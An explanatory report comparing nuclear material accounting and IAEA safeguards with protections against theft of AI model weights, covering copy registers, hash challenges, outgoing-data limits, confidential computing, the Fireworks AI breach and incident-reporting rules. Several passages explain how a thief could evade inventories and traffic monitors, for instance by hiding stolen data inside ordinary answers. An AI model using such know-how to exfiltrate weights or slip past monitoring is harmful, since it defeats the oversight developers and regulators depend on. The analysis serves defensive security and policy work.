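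By 1994, MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, or more than eight significant quantities. Fifteen per cent of that is about 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, inspectors couldn't exclude, with 95% confidence, that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, which cost $100 million in all. In November 1996, it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, although it was still above one significant quantity.

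In January 2003, Japan admitted that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel was supposed to contain. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, attributing the other 147 kg to liquid waste (106 kg), radioactive decay (29 kg) and the metal casings of the fuel (12 kg). These explanations may well be right, but Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could have known the amounts so precisely. The IAEA calls entries such as discards and nuclear losses "MUF tuners" when an operator could use them, unverified, to adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) to a desired value. If nobody has checked these entries, a balanced account is weak evidence that no material is missing.

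The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England lost far more plutonium in a single leak. A broken pipe to one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material leaked dissolved spent fuel for at least eight months before staff found the leak in 2005. By then 83.4 cubic metres of liquid had accumulated, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities of plutonium.

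Kuperman and colleagues present this as a failure of accounting, and the accounting was too slow. The European inspectors responsible for the plant were supposed to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, and the operator had claimed near-real-time accounting. But the accounts did produce the first sign that something was wrong. Several of the safety detectors were not working properly, but in March 2005 the operator's safeguards department noticed that less material was reaching the tank than the shipping figures implied. Staff found the leak about a month later. The plutonium had gone somewhere else in the plant, so it was missing from the place where the operator measured it.

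### The same balance for model weights

Suppose a developer keeps a register of all copies of one model. It lists twelve copies at the start of the month. Staff make three more during the month and delete two. At the end of the month, an inspector visits every device on the register, checks the hash of each file and finds thirteen copies:

$$\text{MUF} = (12 + 3 - 2) - 13 = 0.$$

Suppose that during the month an employee also copied the file to a private drive and took the drive home. The register still lists thirteen copies, the inspector still finds thirteen, and MUF is still zero.

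It helps to write down the entries that an honest bookkeeper would have made. The employee first created a copy, so $X$ should have been four instead of three. The employee then took that copy away, so $Y$ should have been three instead of two:

$$\text{MUF} = (12 + 4 - 3) - 13 = 0.$$

The two missing entries cancel each other out. If the employee had stolen one of the registered drives instead, only the removal would have been unrecorded. The inspector would have found twelve copies, and MUF would have been one.

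More precise measurement cannot reveal copying. In the plutonium plant, measurement error hides the loss $L$. The chance of an alarm depends on $L/\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, so halving the error halves the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect. When someone copies a file, $L$ is zero, so the chance of an alarm stays at the false alarm rate however small the error is. Inspectors can count files exactly, which also eliminates false alarms, so the test never gives an alarm. Closing the balance every minute instead of every month would not help, because $L$ would still be zero each time.

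A nuclear inspector counts material to confirm that enough of it is still in the plant, since material in the plant cannot also be in a bomb. An inspector of weights would have to show that no copies exist anywhere beyond those counted, which is again the problem of completeness.

If the inspector did come across the fourteenth copy on a device inside the company, the equation would give

$$\text{MUF} = (12 + 3 - 2) - 14 = -1,$$

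which in nuclear accounting would be a gain. So an inventory can reveal copying in principle, but only if the extra copy is somewhere the inspector looks.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar problem with undeclared production. The operator of an enrichment plant could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it after the inspectors have left, and take out the product. Neither the uranium nor the product would appear in the books, so the accounts of declared uranium would still balance. In 2005, Cochran quoted an assessment by Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that inspectors could not then detect low-enriched uranium produced in this way beyond the declared rate. To detect it, inspectors have to look at what the plant is doing, for example by visiting the centrifuge halls unannounced. They can also look for the uranium supply and centrifuge time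 that secret enrichment requires, whereas an employee can copy a file with just a drive and permission to read it.

Documents, like files, can be copied without anything going missing from an inventory. John Walker's spy ring sold the Soviet Union copies of American naval cipher keys for about 17 years. For weights, a regime might try to detect the copying itself, for instance by measuring how much data leaves a facility. This would measure a flow, and it would have to work at the time of the theft, because a later inventory of the stock would find nothing missing.

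### What a register can catch

A register of copies is still worth keeping. For each device, it might list the serial number, the location, the person responsible, and the file's hash, creation date and any deletion date.

The simplest use of an inventory is to find missing drives. A drive is a physical object that can only be in one place, so a collection of drives can be treated as an item facility. If the register lists thirteen drives and the inspector finds twelve, someone has to explain where the other one is. This would detect a stolen drive, or a backup that a courier lost on the way to another site.

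Inspectors can also scan devices for copies that nobody registered. Without a register, nobody would know which copies were supposed to be there. Many unregistered copies would have an innocent explanation. For example, a researcher might have copied the model to a faster machine for an experiment and forgotten about it. Finding these copies is still useful because forgotten copies tend to have weaker protection.

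Deletions need checking for the same reason as the discarded plutonium at Tokai. When someone deletes a file, the operating system usually just marks the space as free, and the data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. There may also be an automatic backup. An inspector who can examine the device, including its free space, can find deletions that never took effect. A holder that reports a deletion but moves the file to a hidden drive is more likely to escape detection, because the register and the inspector's count will both be one copy lower.

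Hashes make checks of the registered files very reliable, as long as the inspector doesn't accept a stored hash. A dishonest holder could delete or replace the file, keep its old hash (only 256 bits with SHA-256, a widely used method) and give that to the inspector. The inspector can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and asking for the hash of the number and the file together. The holder can't work out the answer in advance and needs the whole file to produce it.

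Even then, a correct response shows only that the device could read the file. It might have fetched the file from another device over the network, much as a state might borrow uranium from a neighbouring plant during an inspection. The inspector could disconnect the device first, or check all thirteen devices at once. These precautions make it harder to claim copies that don't exist. But the hash check doesn't detect copies that a holder leaves undeclared, which are more worrying.

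Hashes are also a weak tool for finding unregistered copies. A scanner that looks for the known hash will find a forgotten copy, because nobody tried to disguise it, but it will miss one whose weights someone has encrypted, split into pieces or rounded slightly. A stricter inspector could ask the company to explain every large block of data on every device and provide keys for the encrypted ones. This would make disguise much harder on the devices the inspector sees, but it would also expose nearly everything else the company stores.

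Scanning a random selection of devices would be cheaper, and nuclear inspectors do something similar with fuel. Suppose there are $N$ items in a store, and a state would have to tamper with at least $D$ of them to obtain one significant quantity. If $\beta$ is the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors are willing to accept, the IAEA formula for the number of items to check is

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right),$$

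rounded up. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a tampered item when they check it. In the earlier example, each fuel assembly contained about 500 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, or 20 kg of uranium-235. A state would need four assemblies to get 75 kg, so $D = 4$. In a store with 210 assemblies, inspectors would have to check 92 for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those with missing material.

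With model weights, one extra copy is enough, and it may fit on one drive. Then $D = 1$, and the inspector has to scan 189 of 210 drives for the same 90% chance of finding it, so sampling saves little work. But a program can read a terabyte from a fast drive in minutes, and many drives can be scanned in parallel, so a complete scan is far more practical for drives than for fuel assemblies.

A developer would also have to decide what to enter in the register. Servers load copies into memory, and these disappear when the machines are switched off. If every such copy counted, $X$ and $Y$ could each reach thousands of entries a day. Registering the stored files and the devices allowed to hold the weights is simpler, but the register then no longer counts every copy.

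None of these checks cover a device that the holder hides. If a government has promised to keep a model in three data centres and secretly runs it in a fourth, it can give inspectors full access to the three, and they will find every drive, hash and deletion in order. An inventory of declared plants would also miss a hidden store of nuclear fuel. But the fuel must have come from a mine or another plant, which may have records of it, whereas copying a model removes nothing from the place where the copy was made.

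### The register in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's guidance for AI developers already includes something like this register. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets out measures to protect unreleased model parameters. The measure it lists for keeping account of all stored copies is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". It does not mention hashes or a periodic count of copies.

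The duty has a narrow scope. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation.

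The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. For other models, the commitment lasts until the model becomes publicly downloadable or its parameters are securely deleted, so it still covers a model that customers can only use over the internet. Signatories may also replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim if they justify this in the model report they give to the EU's AI Office.

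The registry is internal, so the developer both keeps and checks it. The report to the AI Office must describe the security measures but doesn't have to list the devices. Under the code, the developer should also get independent security reviews if its own expertise is inadequate. This arrangement is reasonable for a rule meant to protect developers from theft, since an honest developer wants accurate records, but it would be much less useful against a developer that was secretly passing on copies.

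Under a separate measure in the code, signatories are supposed to control access to every device that stores the parameters, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. If the alert works, it records copying that the inventory misses. Signatories also have five days to notify the AI Office of a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the theft of weights, starting when they become aware that their model was involved. They would not learn of that involvement from the registry alone.

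## Could the theft of weights be detected in time?

An inventory cannot reveal a stolen copy, so a regime would have to detect the copying while it was happening or soon afterwards. How soon depends on how quickly a thief could use the file. Similarly, nuclear inspectors aim to detect a diversion of plutonium before the state has had time to make bomb parts from it.

### Conversion time and detection time

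The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive, excluding transport of the material to the workshop and assembly of the device. Detection time is the longest that a diversion may go unnoticed by inspectors. Where the IAEA cannot rule out hidden facilities, it sets the detection time roughly equal to the conversion time and uses the detection time to choose a timeliness goal for each kind of material.

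| Diverted material | Work still to do | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | Shape the metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | Turn the compound into metal and shape it | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Separate it from radioactive waste first | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
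| Low-enriched uranium | Enrich it first | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors come. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, and a store of low-enriched uranium about once a year. The IAEA may relax the goals for a state if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared material or activity. In 2005, Cochran noted that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals.

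He checks the shortest conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge shipped the uranium metal to Los Alamos in small batches. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last components in nine days or less in July 1945, so 7 to 10 days seems realistic for metal. He finds three weeks too long for plutonium compounds, because a small laboratory could turn a few significant quantities into metal within days.

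For irradiated fuel, the time depends on whether the state already has a plant to separate the plutonium. An Oak Ridge study that Cochran cites estimated that a state could build a crude one in four to six months and produce the first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after starting it. If the state had built the plant in secret beforehand, only the week of processing and the shaping of the metal would remain.

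Cochran mainly objects that detection can come too late for any response. The detection goal for plutonium metal is one month, but the conversion time is 7 to 10 days. A state that took the metal the day after an inspection could therefore finish the weapon components about three weeks before the next one. Even if the theft were detected instantly, there would be only 7 to 10 days for IAEA staff to investigate and report to the agency's Board of Governors, for the Board to report to the UN Security Council, and for governments to put enough pressure on the state to stop it. Cochran thinks the reports alone would take longer than that.

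The standard agreement gives safeguards a second purpose, deterrence "by the risk of early detection". A state that expects discovery within a month has to reckon with sanctions or an attack, even if it will have a bomb by then. Few states would be as well prepared as the IAEA's estimates assume. Cochran's objection is still hard to answer for separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium, but it is weaker for low-enriched uranium, because an early alarm would leave at least some months for diplomacy.

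The speed of the diversion also matters. The IAEA glossary calls a diversion abrupt if the state takes one significant quantity or more in less time than the period between two material balances, and protracted if the state takes the same amount gradually over the whole period. Frequent inspections are meant to catch abrupt diversion, but measurement error in the accounts makes protracted diversion harder to catch. Cochran estimates that a state could take one significant quantity of plutonium without detection in about a month if it had a large reprocessing plant, or in about a year if it had a pilot plant.

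### From the first byte to the first answer

In the race against detection, a thief first has to transfer the model weights out of controlled custody and then start using them.

The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. With $S$ bytes to move at $r$ bits per second,

$$t_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{8S}{r}.$$

Sending a one-terabyte file over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes $8 \times 10^{12} / 10^{10} = 800$ seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also gives times for a 0.5-terabyte file, since a thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them.

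| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 50 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 500 days |

Putting stolen weights to use corresponds to conversion. A thief who already has the chips and software only has to load the weights into the chips' memory, which takes less than two minutes at 10 gigabytes per second. A less prepared thief might need days or weeks to rent chips or to work out an unusual model design from the files. Further training to remove the model's refusals would also take some time. If the developer has encrypted the file and the thief doesn't have the key, the thief may never be able to use the weights. Otherwise, a prepared thief with a fast connection could get the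 model's first answer less than half an hour after stealing the first byte.

Stolen access keys, which let a customer's software send requests to a model, provide some evidence of how fast thieves act. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases that the cybersecurity firm Wiz traced after a wave of attacks on AI platforms. In both, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes. Heavy use came later, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours from the fourth day in one case and about 1.7 million in 13 hours on the seventh day in the other. A warning in the days before the heavy use would have prevented most of the damage because the owners could have cancelled the keys, but a developer cannot cancel a file of weights on someone else's machine.

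Inspections on a nuclear-style schedule would be too infrequent to stop a 13-minute transfer. That would require continuous monitoring and a way to cut the connection automatically. A limit of one gigabyte a day would make the theft protracted rather than abrupt. Even a monthly check of the traffic records could then catch the thief with about 30 gigabytes, or 3% of the file, and a check after a year could do so with 36.5%. Either check would be in time, because a partial copy is nearly worthless.

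If $f$ is the share of the file that a thief can have before it becomes useful, the outgoing rate has to satisfy

$$r < \frac{8fS}{t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}}}.$$

Suppose the smallest usable version is 0.5 terabytes and the developer cautiously sets $f$ at one half. The thief must then get no more than 250 gigabytes. If detection and response together take 30 days, the limit has to be about 8 gigabytes a day, but if they take an hour, it can be as high as about 0.55 gigabits per second.

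A limit on how much data can leave has to apply to all routes together. Every site holds the same file, so a thief with access to ten data centres could take a different tenth from each. If each site had its own limit of one gigabyte a day, the thief could take a one-terabyte file in 100 days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

A model stolen slowly may also be out of date long before 1,000 days have passed, whereas plutonium stolen at 20 grams a day would still add up to a bomb. If the developer retrains the model during the theft, pieces of the old version may not fit with pieces of the new one.

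### Limits on outgoing data

At least two developers have described controls of this kind. In May 2025, when Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, it announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. The company said that because the weights are so large, stealing them would create unusual traffic that its systems could block. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. OpenAI had described a different control in June 2024. Its research environment allowed outgoing traffic only to listed internet destinations.

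Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither gave a figure for a limit. They still suggest that the idea is at least partly practical, but a company that sells a model's answers has to let a lot of data out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, which would exceed the size of a one-terabyte model in less than two days. A limit of one gigabyte a day would allow only about 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token. A large service therefore can't apply such a limit to all its traffic. It can send answers through a separate gateway that passes only text to known customers, and apply the strict limit to everything else.

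Legitimate answers are then the equivalent of process losses in a bulk plant. Suppose a service normally sends out 600 gigabytes a day, with random variation of 5%, or 30 gigabytes. If the developer accepts a false alarm on 5% of days, as in the earlier plutonium example, the alarm threshold is about 49 gigabytes above normal. A thief who tries to take the whole terabyte through the gateway in one day will almost certainly set off the alarm, but taking 10 gigabytes a day raises the daily chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 9.5%.

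The developer can also monitor the running total. Over 100 days, the stolen data add up to 1,000 gigabytes, while independent daily variations partly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of $30 \times \sqrt{100} = 300$ gigabytes. The chance of an alarm on the total is then about 95%, but it gets that high only around the time the theft is complete. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows exactly how much traffic to expect. A forecast that is 2% too high allows for an extra 12 gigabytes a day, which is enough to hide the whole theft.

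It would be better to compare the traffic with a record of what the service did than with a forecast. If the gateway measures 600 gigabytes and the log of answers accounts for 599, the developer has one gigabyte to explain. This is a material balance for a flow, similar to comparing a nuclear shipper's figure with the receiver's. The remaining error comes from sources such as repeated transmissions and the extra data that networks add to each message. But a thief could disguise stolen data as ordinary answers, which counting bytes would not reveal.

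Developers sometimes move a whole model out of a data centre to set it up at a cloud company, and a transfer of one terabyte would then be normal. The developer can require two people to approve the transfer and check that the file arrives where it should, much as the IAEA matches shipments with receipts. These checks help against an outsider or a single dishonest employee, but not against a developer that is secretly passing on copies. An international inspector would need a separate measurement of the traffic and the right to ask what any large transfer contained.

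### What a late warning can still do

If inspectors find diverted plutonium before the state has made a bomb from it, the state can return it or someone can seize it, which ends the danger from that material. A warning about stolen weights can have the same effect only during the transfer, while the developer can still cut the connection and leave the thief with an incomplete file. After the transfer is complete, getting the file back can't undo the loss, since the thief may have copied it again.

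A late warning is still useful. The developer can close the route the thief used, protect its next model, and alert the people the stolen model might harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and have them repaired. Investigators are more likely to identify the thief while the logs are fresh. If they do, a government can try to seize the computers that run the stolen model or cut off the supply of new ones, which limits the thief's use of it.

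These responses lose value gradually as the thief uses the model. Conversion time ends with a set of finished bomb parts, whereas the harm from a stolen model accumulates task by task. A warning after a month might come too late to stop the first attacks but still help against later ones. The exception is a single use with irreversible results, such as help with a biological weapon.

Detection is a weaker deterrent to the theft of weights than to nuclear diversion. The IAEA knows which state it is inspecting, so when it discovers a diversion, it also knows who is responsible. A company that discovers a theft of weights may know only that someone used an employee's password.

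### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. Its public statements show how long it can take to confirm that an intruder has reached weights.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) and published its first notice on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Infobae reports that, in this notice, Fireworks said the intruder had read environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords and keys, from evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. It also said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

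On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines and ran an unauthorised program, which led to what the company called "additional customer data impact" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, according to 杨.

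Fireworks reported the finding about weights in an updated notice on 9 November, which said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, attributes this finding to the investigation of the early October breach. The company had at first found no evidence of access to models in that breach.

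Other reports are less clear about which intrusion was responsible. 杨 gives a single list of losses for both. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" just after describing the second intrusion, and the Russian business magazine Инк includes weights in the losses from an incident it dates to 23 October. Bloomberg's account is the most specific, so the first intrusion is more likely to have been responsible.

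On that reading, 34 days passed between the discovery of the intrusion and the public statement that it had reached weights, slightly longer than the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry more than 3,600 one-terabyte files. Some customers may have learned privately before 9 November that weights were involved, but the experience of Notion, a workplace software company, suggests that Fireworks was still working out the losses. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks told Notion of unauthorised access on 2 November, and the developers at first believed it involved only artificial test data. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might be included, and the list of losses was not final until 8 November.

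The phrase "incomplete models" could refer to parts of finished files, which would probably be of little use, or to complete files from models still in training, which might work almost as well as the final versions. If a customer was adapting a model that anyone can download, even a small add-on file might contain everything that was secret. The statements also describe access, and a record that someone has read a file doesn't show whether they kept a copy. A cautious owner would have to assume they did, since anyone who can read the whole file can copy it.

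The attackers may not have been after the weights. Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated group and described the intrusions as part of a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. There is also no sign that the files included a frontier model. Even a late warning can help make another theft harder. Fireworks replaced credentials, isolated affected systems, restricted network routes and, for some services, temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves. However, these steps do not recover any stolen weights.

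### Duties to report stolen weights

A warning helps other people only if the victim passes it on. Under the IAEA's standard comprehensive agreement, a state must send a special report "without delay" if unusual circumstances lead it to believe that more than an agreed amount of nuclear material has been, or may have been, lost. It must do the same if an unexpected change in the containment, such as a damaged wall, has made unauthorised removal possible. The state therefore has to report before it knows whether anything is missing. The IAEA can then verify the report with a special inspection.

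The rules for AI developers differ in what sets off the duty as well as in the deadline.

| Rules | What the developer or state must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreement | Possible loss above a limit, or containment that now allows removal | Without delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including theft of weights | 5 days after learning that the model was involved |
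| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, with theft of weights on the list in the 2025 bill | 72 hours |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and used it quietly, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft. A report made only after someone was hurt would have lost most of its value as an early warning.

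The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to the IAEA's approach. Developers would have had to report the theft or inadvertent release of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. They would have had 72 hours from learning of the incident or having grounds for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Amendments in 2026 kept the 72 hours but brought most of the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's wording, and they appear to have added California's condition of death or injury.

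The EU rules come closest to requiring companies to report the theft itself. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds the five-day deadline for companies that have signed it. These companies must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may be hard to define when a theft is resolved, since the stolen copy remains usable.

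All these rules apply to developers of very large models, so they probably don't cover a company such as Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models. But its case shows how much the reporting date depends on the trigger. A code signatory in the same position could have argued that its five days began only when it found that the intruder had reached weights, perhaps in November. Under a rule that followed the IAEA's standard for containment, it would have had to report as soon as it knew that stolen credentials could open its customers' accounts, perhaps as early as 6 October.

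## What can seals, surveillance and secure hardware do for weights?

Inspecting a file after a theft cannot reveal that someone has copied it, so a safeguards regime for weights would have to monitor the file constantly or make it very hard to copy. Nuclear inspectors also have to cover the time when they are away from a plant. They use containment (walls, containers and seals meant to show whether anyone has got past them) and surveillance (cameras and other sensors). Both are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved, changed or replaced an item since inspectors last verified it.

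### Between two measurements

After inspectors measure a can of plutonium, they can seal it in a container to avoid measuring it again next month. They thread a metal wire or an optical fibre through the fittings of the lid and join the ends with a seal. Anyone with a pair of cutters can get in, but they can't easily restore the seal to hide the break-in. Each passive seal has a unique number and unique markings on its body, which help inspectors recognise a replacement. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that checks the loop continuously and logs every opening and closing. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container, since an intruder might leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container.

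Cameras and other sensors also monitor material that has to move. A radiation detector at a gateway can confirm that spent fuel has passed through, and another detector counts fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. Some of this equipment works without an inspector present and sends its data to Vienna. The state under inspection might tamper with the data, so the devices authenticate and encrypt it. They also transmit their own status, so inspectors learn about a failed camera early enough to replace it.

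A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone has taken anything, because a worker may have knocked it off by accident or cut it in an emergency. Inspectors settle the question by verifying the material again. If the can still holds the plutonium it held before, they put on a new seal.

Some material, such as spent fuel in a closed storage cask, is very hard to measure again. For such material, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, for example a seal and a camera, so that it still has some evidence if one fails.

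### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over a large stock of enriched uranium. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities starting on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors had carried out near-daily inspections, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

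The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, and the unverified 8 kg is about a fifth of one. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form, uranium hexafluoride.

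The IAEA says it can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of this stock. It also cannot tell whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium. In the period the June report covers, inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although the 2025 strikes had left several other declared facilities untouched. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images couldn't show whether the vehicles were carrying any of this uranium.

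Little had changed by November. The UK government (2026) said in September that Iran had allowed no inspections since the previous report. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* describes another visit to Bushehr that month, but none to the bombed sites. In his report of 13 November, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. He could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is different from concluding that it had. According to The Times of Israel, Iran says talks on restarting inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026, for Reuters) reports that the United States, Britain, France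 and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November.

If inspectors do return, they can weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the result with 440.9 kg. Finding nearly all of the uranium would remove most of the doubt about what happened to it, however long they were away. They wouldn't need surveillance footage from the missing months, because uranium in front of them cannot also be in a weapon. If some is missing, they will know roughly how much. Iran might say the strikes destroyed or scattered it, which could lead to a long argument about residues and losses, as at Tokai.

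Iran also provides an example of a gap in monitoring that measurement cannot repair. In June 2022, it ordered the removal of the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says that it then lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore". For centrifuges, this is presumably because inspectors need to know how many Iran made while nobody was watching, and counting the machines it now shows them would not reveal any it had hidden. Inspectors of model weights would face the same problem after every gap in monitoring.

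### From an encrypted file to a protected chip

A developer can use encryption and special hardware to build something like a sealed container for weights. The first step is to encrypt the stored file, so that a thief who takes the terabyte of data without the key has only random-looking bytes. The key is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the developer can concentrate on protecting a very small secret. But a limit on outgoing data does little to protect the key, because 32 bytes can leave over even a slow connection. The thief needs both the file and the key, which is a good reason to keep them in different places.

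The developer then puts the key in a hardware security module, a device that can use keys but is designed never to reveal them. Banks use such modules for payment cards. An administrator who can operate the module still can't copy the key, but may not need it if they can make the module unlock the file for the wrong machine.

No practical method lets a large model run at a useful speed while its weights stay encrypted, so a chip has to decrypt them at some point. Confidential computing restricts decryption to a protected area that even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read, and it encrypts the data again whenever they leave that area.

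Before the module releases the key, it has to establish that it is dealing with a genuine chip in its protected state. It does this through attestation. The module sends the chip a fresh random number $n$. The chip computes a hash $h$ of the software it has loaded, adds a description $s$ of its protection settings, and signs all three with a secret key $k$ that belongs to that chip:

$$\text{report} = \left(h,\; s,\; n,\; \text{Sign}_k(h, s, n)\right).$$

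The module checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. If $h$ matches a program on the approved list and $s$ shows the protection is on, the module sends the file key, encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt it.

A report from secure hardware, like a seal, shows the inspector that one particular device is intact. It doesn't show that the approved program is safe. If a flaw in the program lets someone write the weights to an ordinary file, the report will still look perfect. The report also doesn't show whether another copy of the weights exists on a machine that never sends reports.

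The last layer is the enclosure around the machine. A nuclear seal only has to show inspectors, perhaps weeks later, that someone has opened the container. For weights, learning of a breach afterwards is usually too late, so the enclosure has to react at once by erasing the keys or disabling the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a design in which a secure processor supervises each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

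All of this works better with fewer copies and fewer people. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, through malice or a stolen password, and that these chances are independent. With $m$ people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^m.$$

The probability is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 5% for 50. The 0.1% figure is invented and real risks aren't independent, but reducing the number of people helps at almost any plausible value. The same formula applies to the number of systems that hold a copy. Reducing that number is harder for a company with a popular product, because it must load the model onto many chips to serve its customers.

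### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments often describe the strength of such defences with a scale from the American research organisation RAND, whose five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified about 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. About a dozen were probably feasible only for states.

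| Security level | Attackers that the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those agencies |

RAND suggests measures that would roughly achieve each level, though it did not intend the levels as a formal standard. These measures make the scale more useful to a regime than a promise of "strong security". RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, running programmes against insider threats, and using confidential computing. Nevo and colleagues thought developers could do most of this within about a year but had not yet done it comprehensively.

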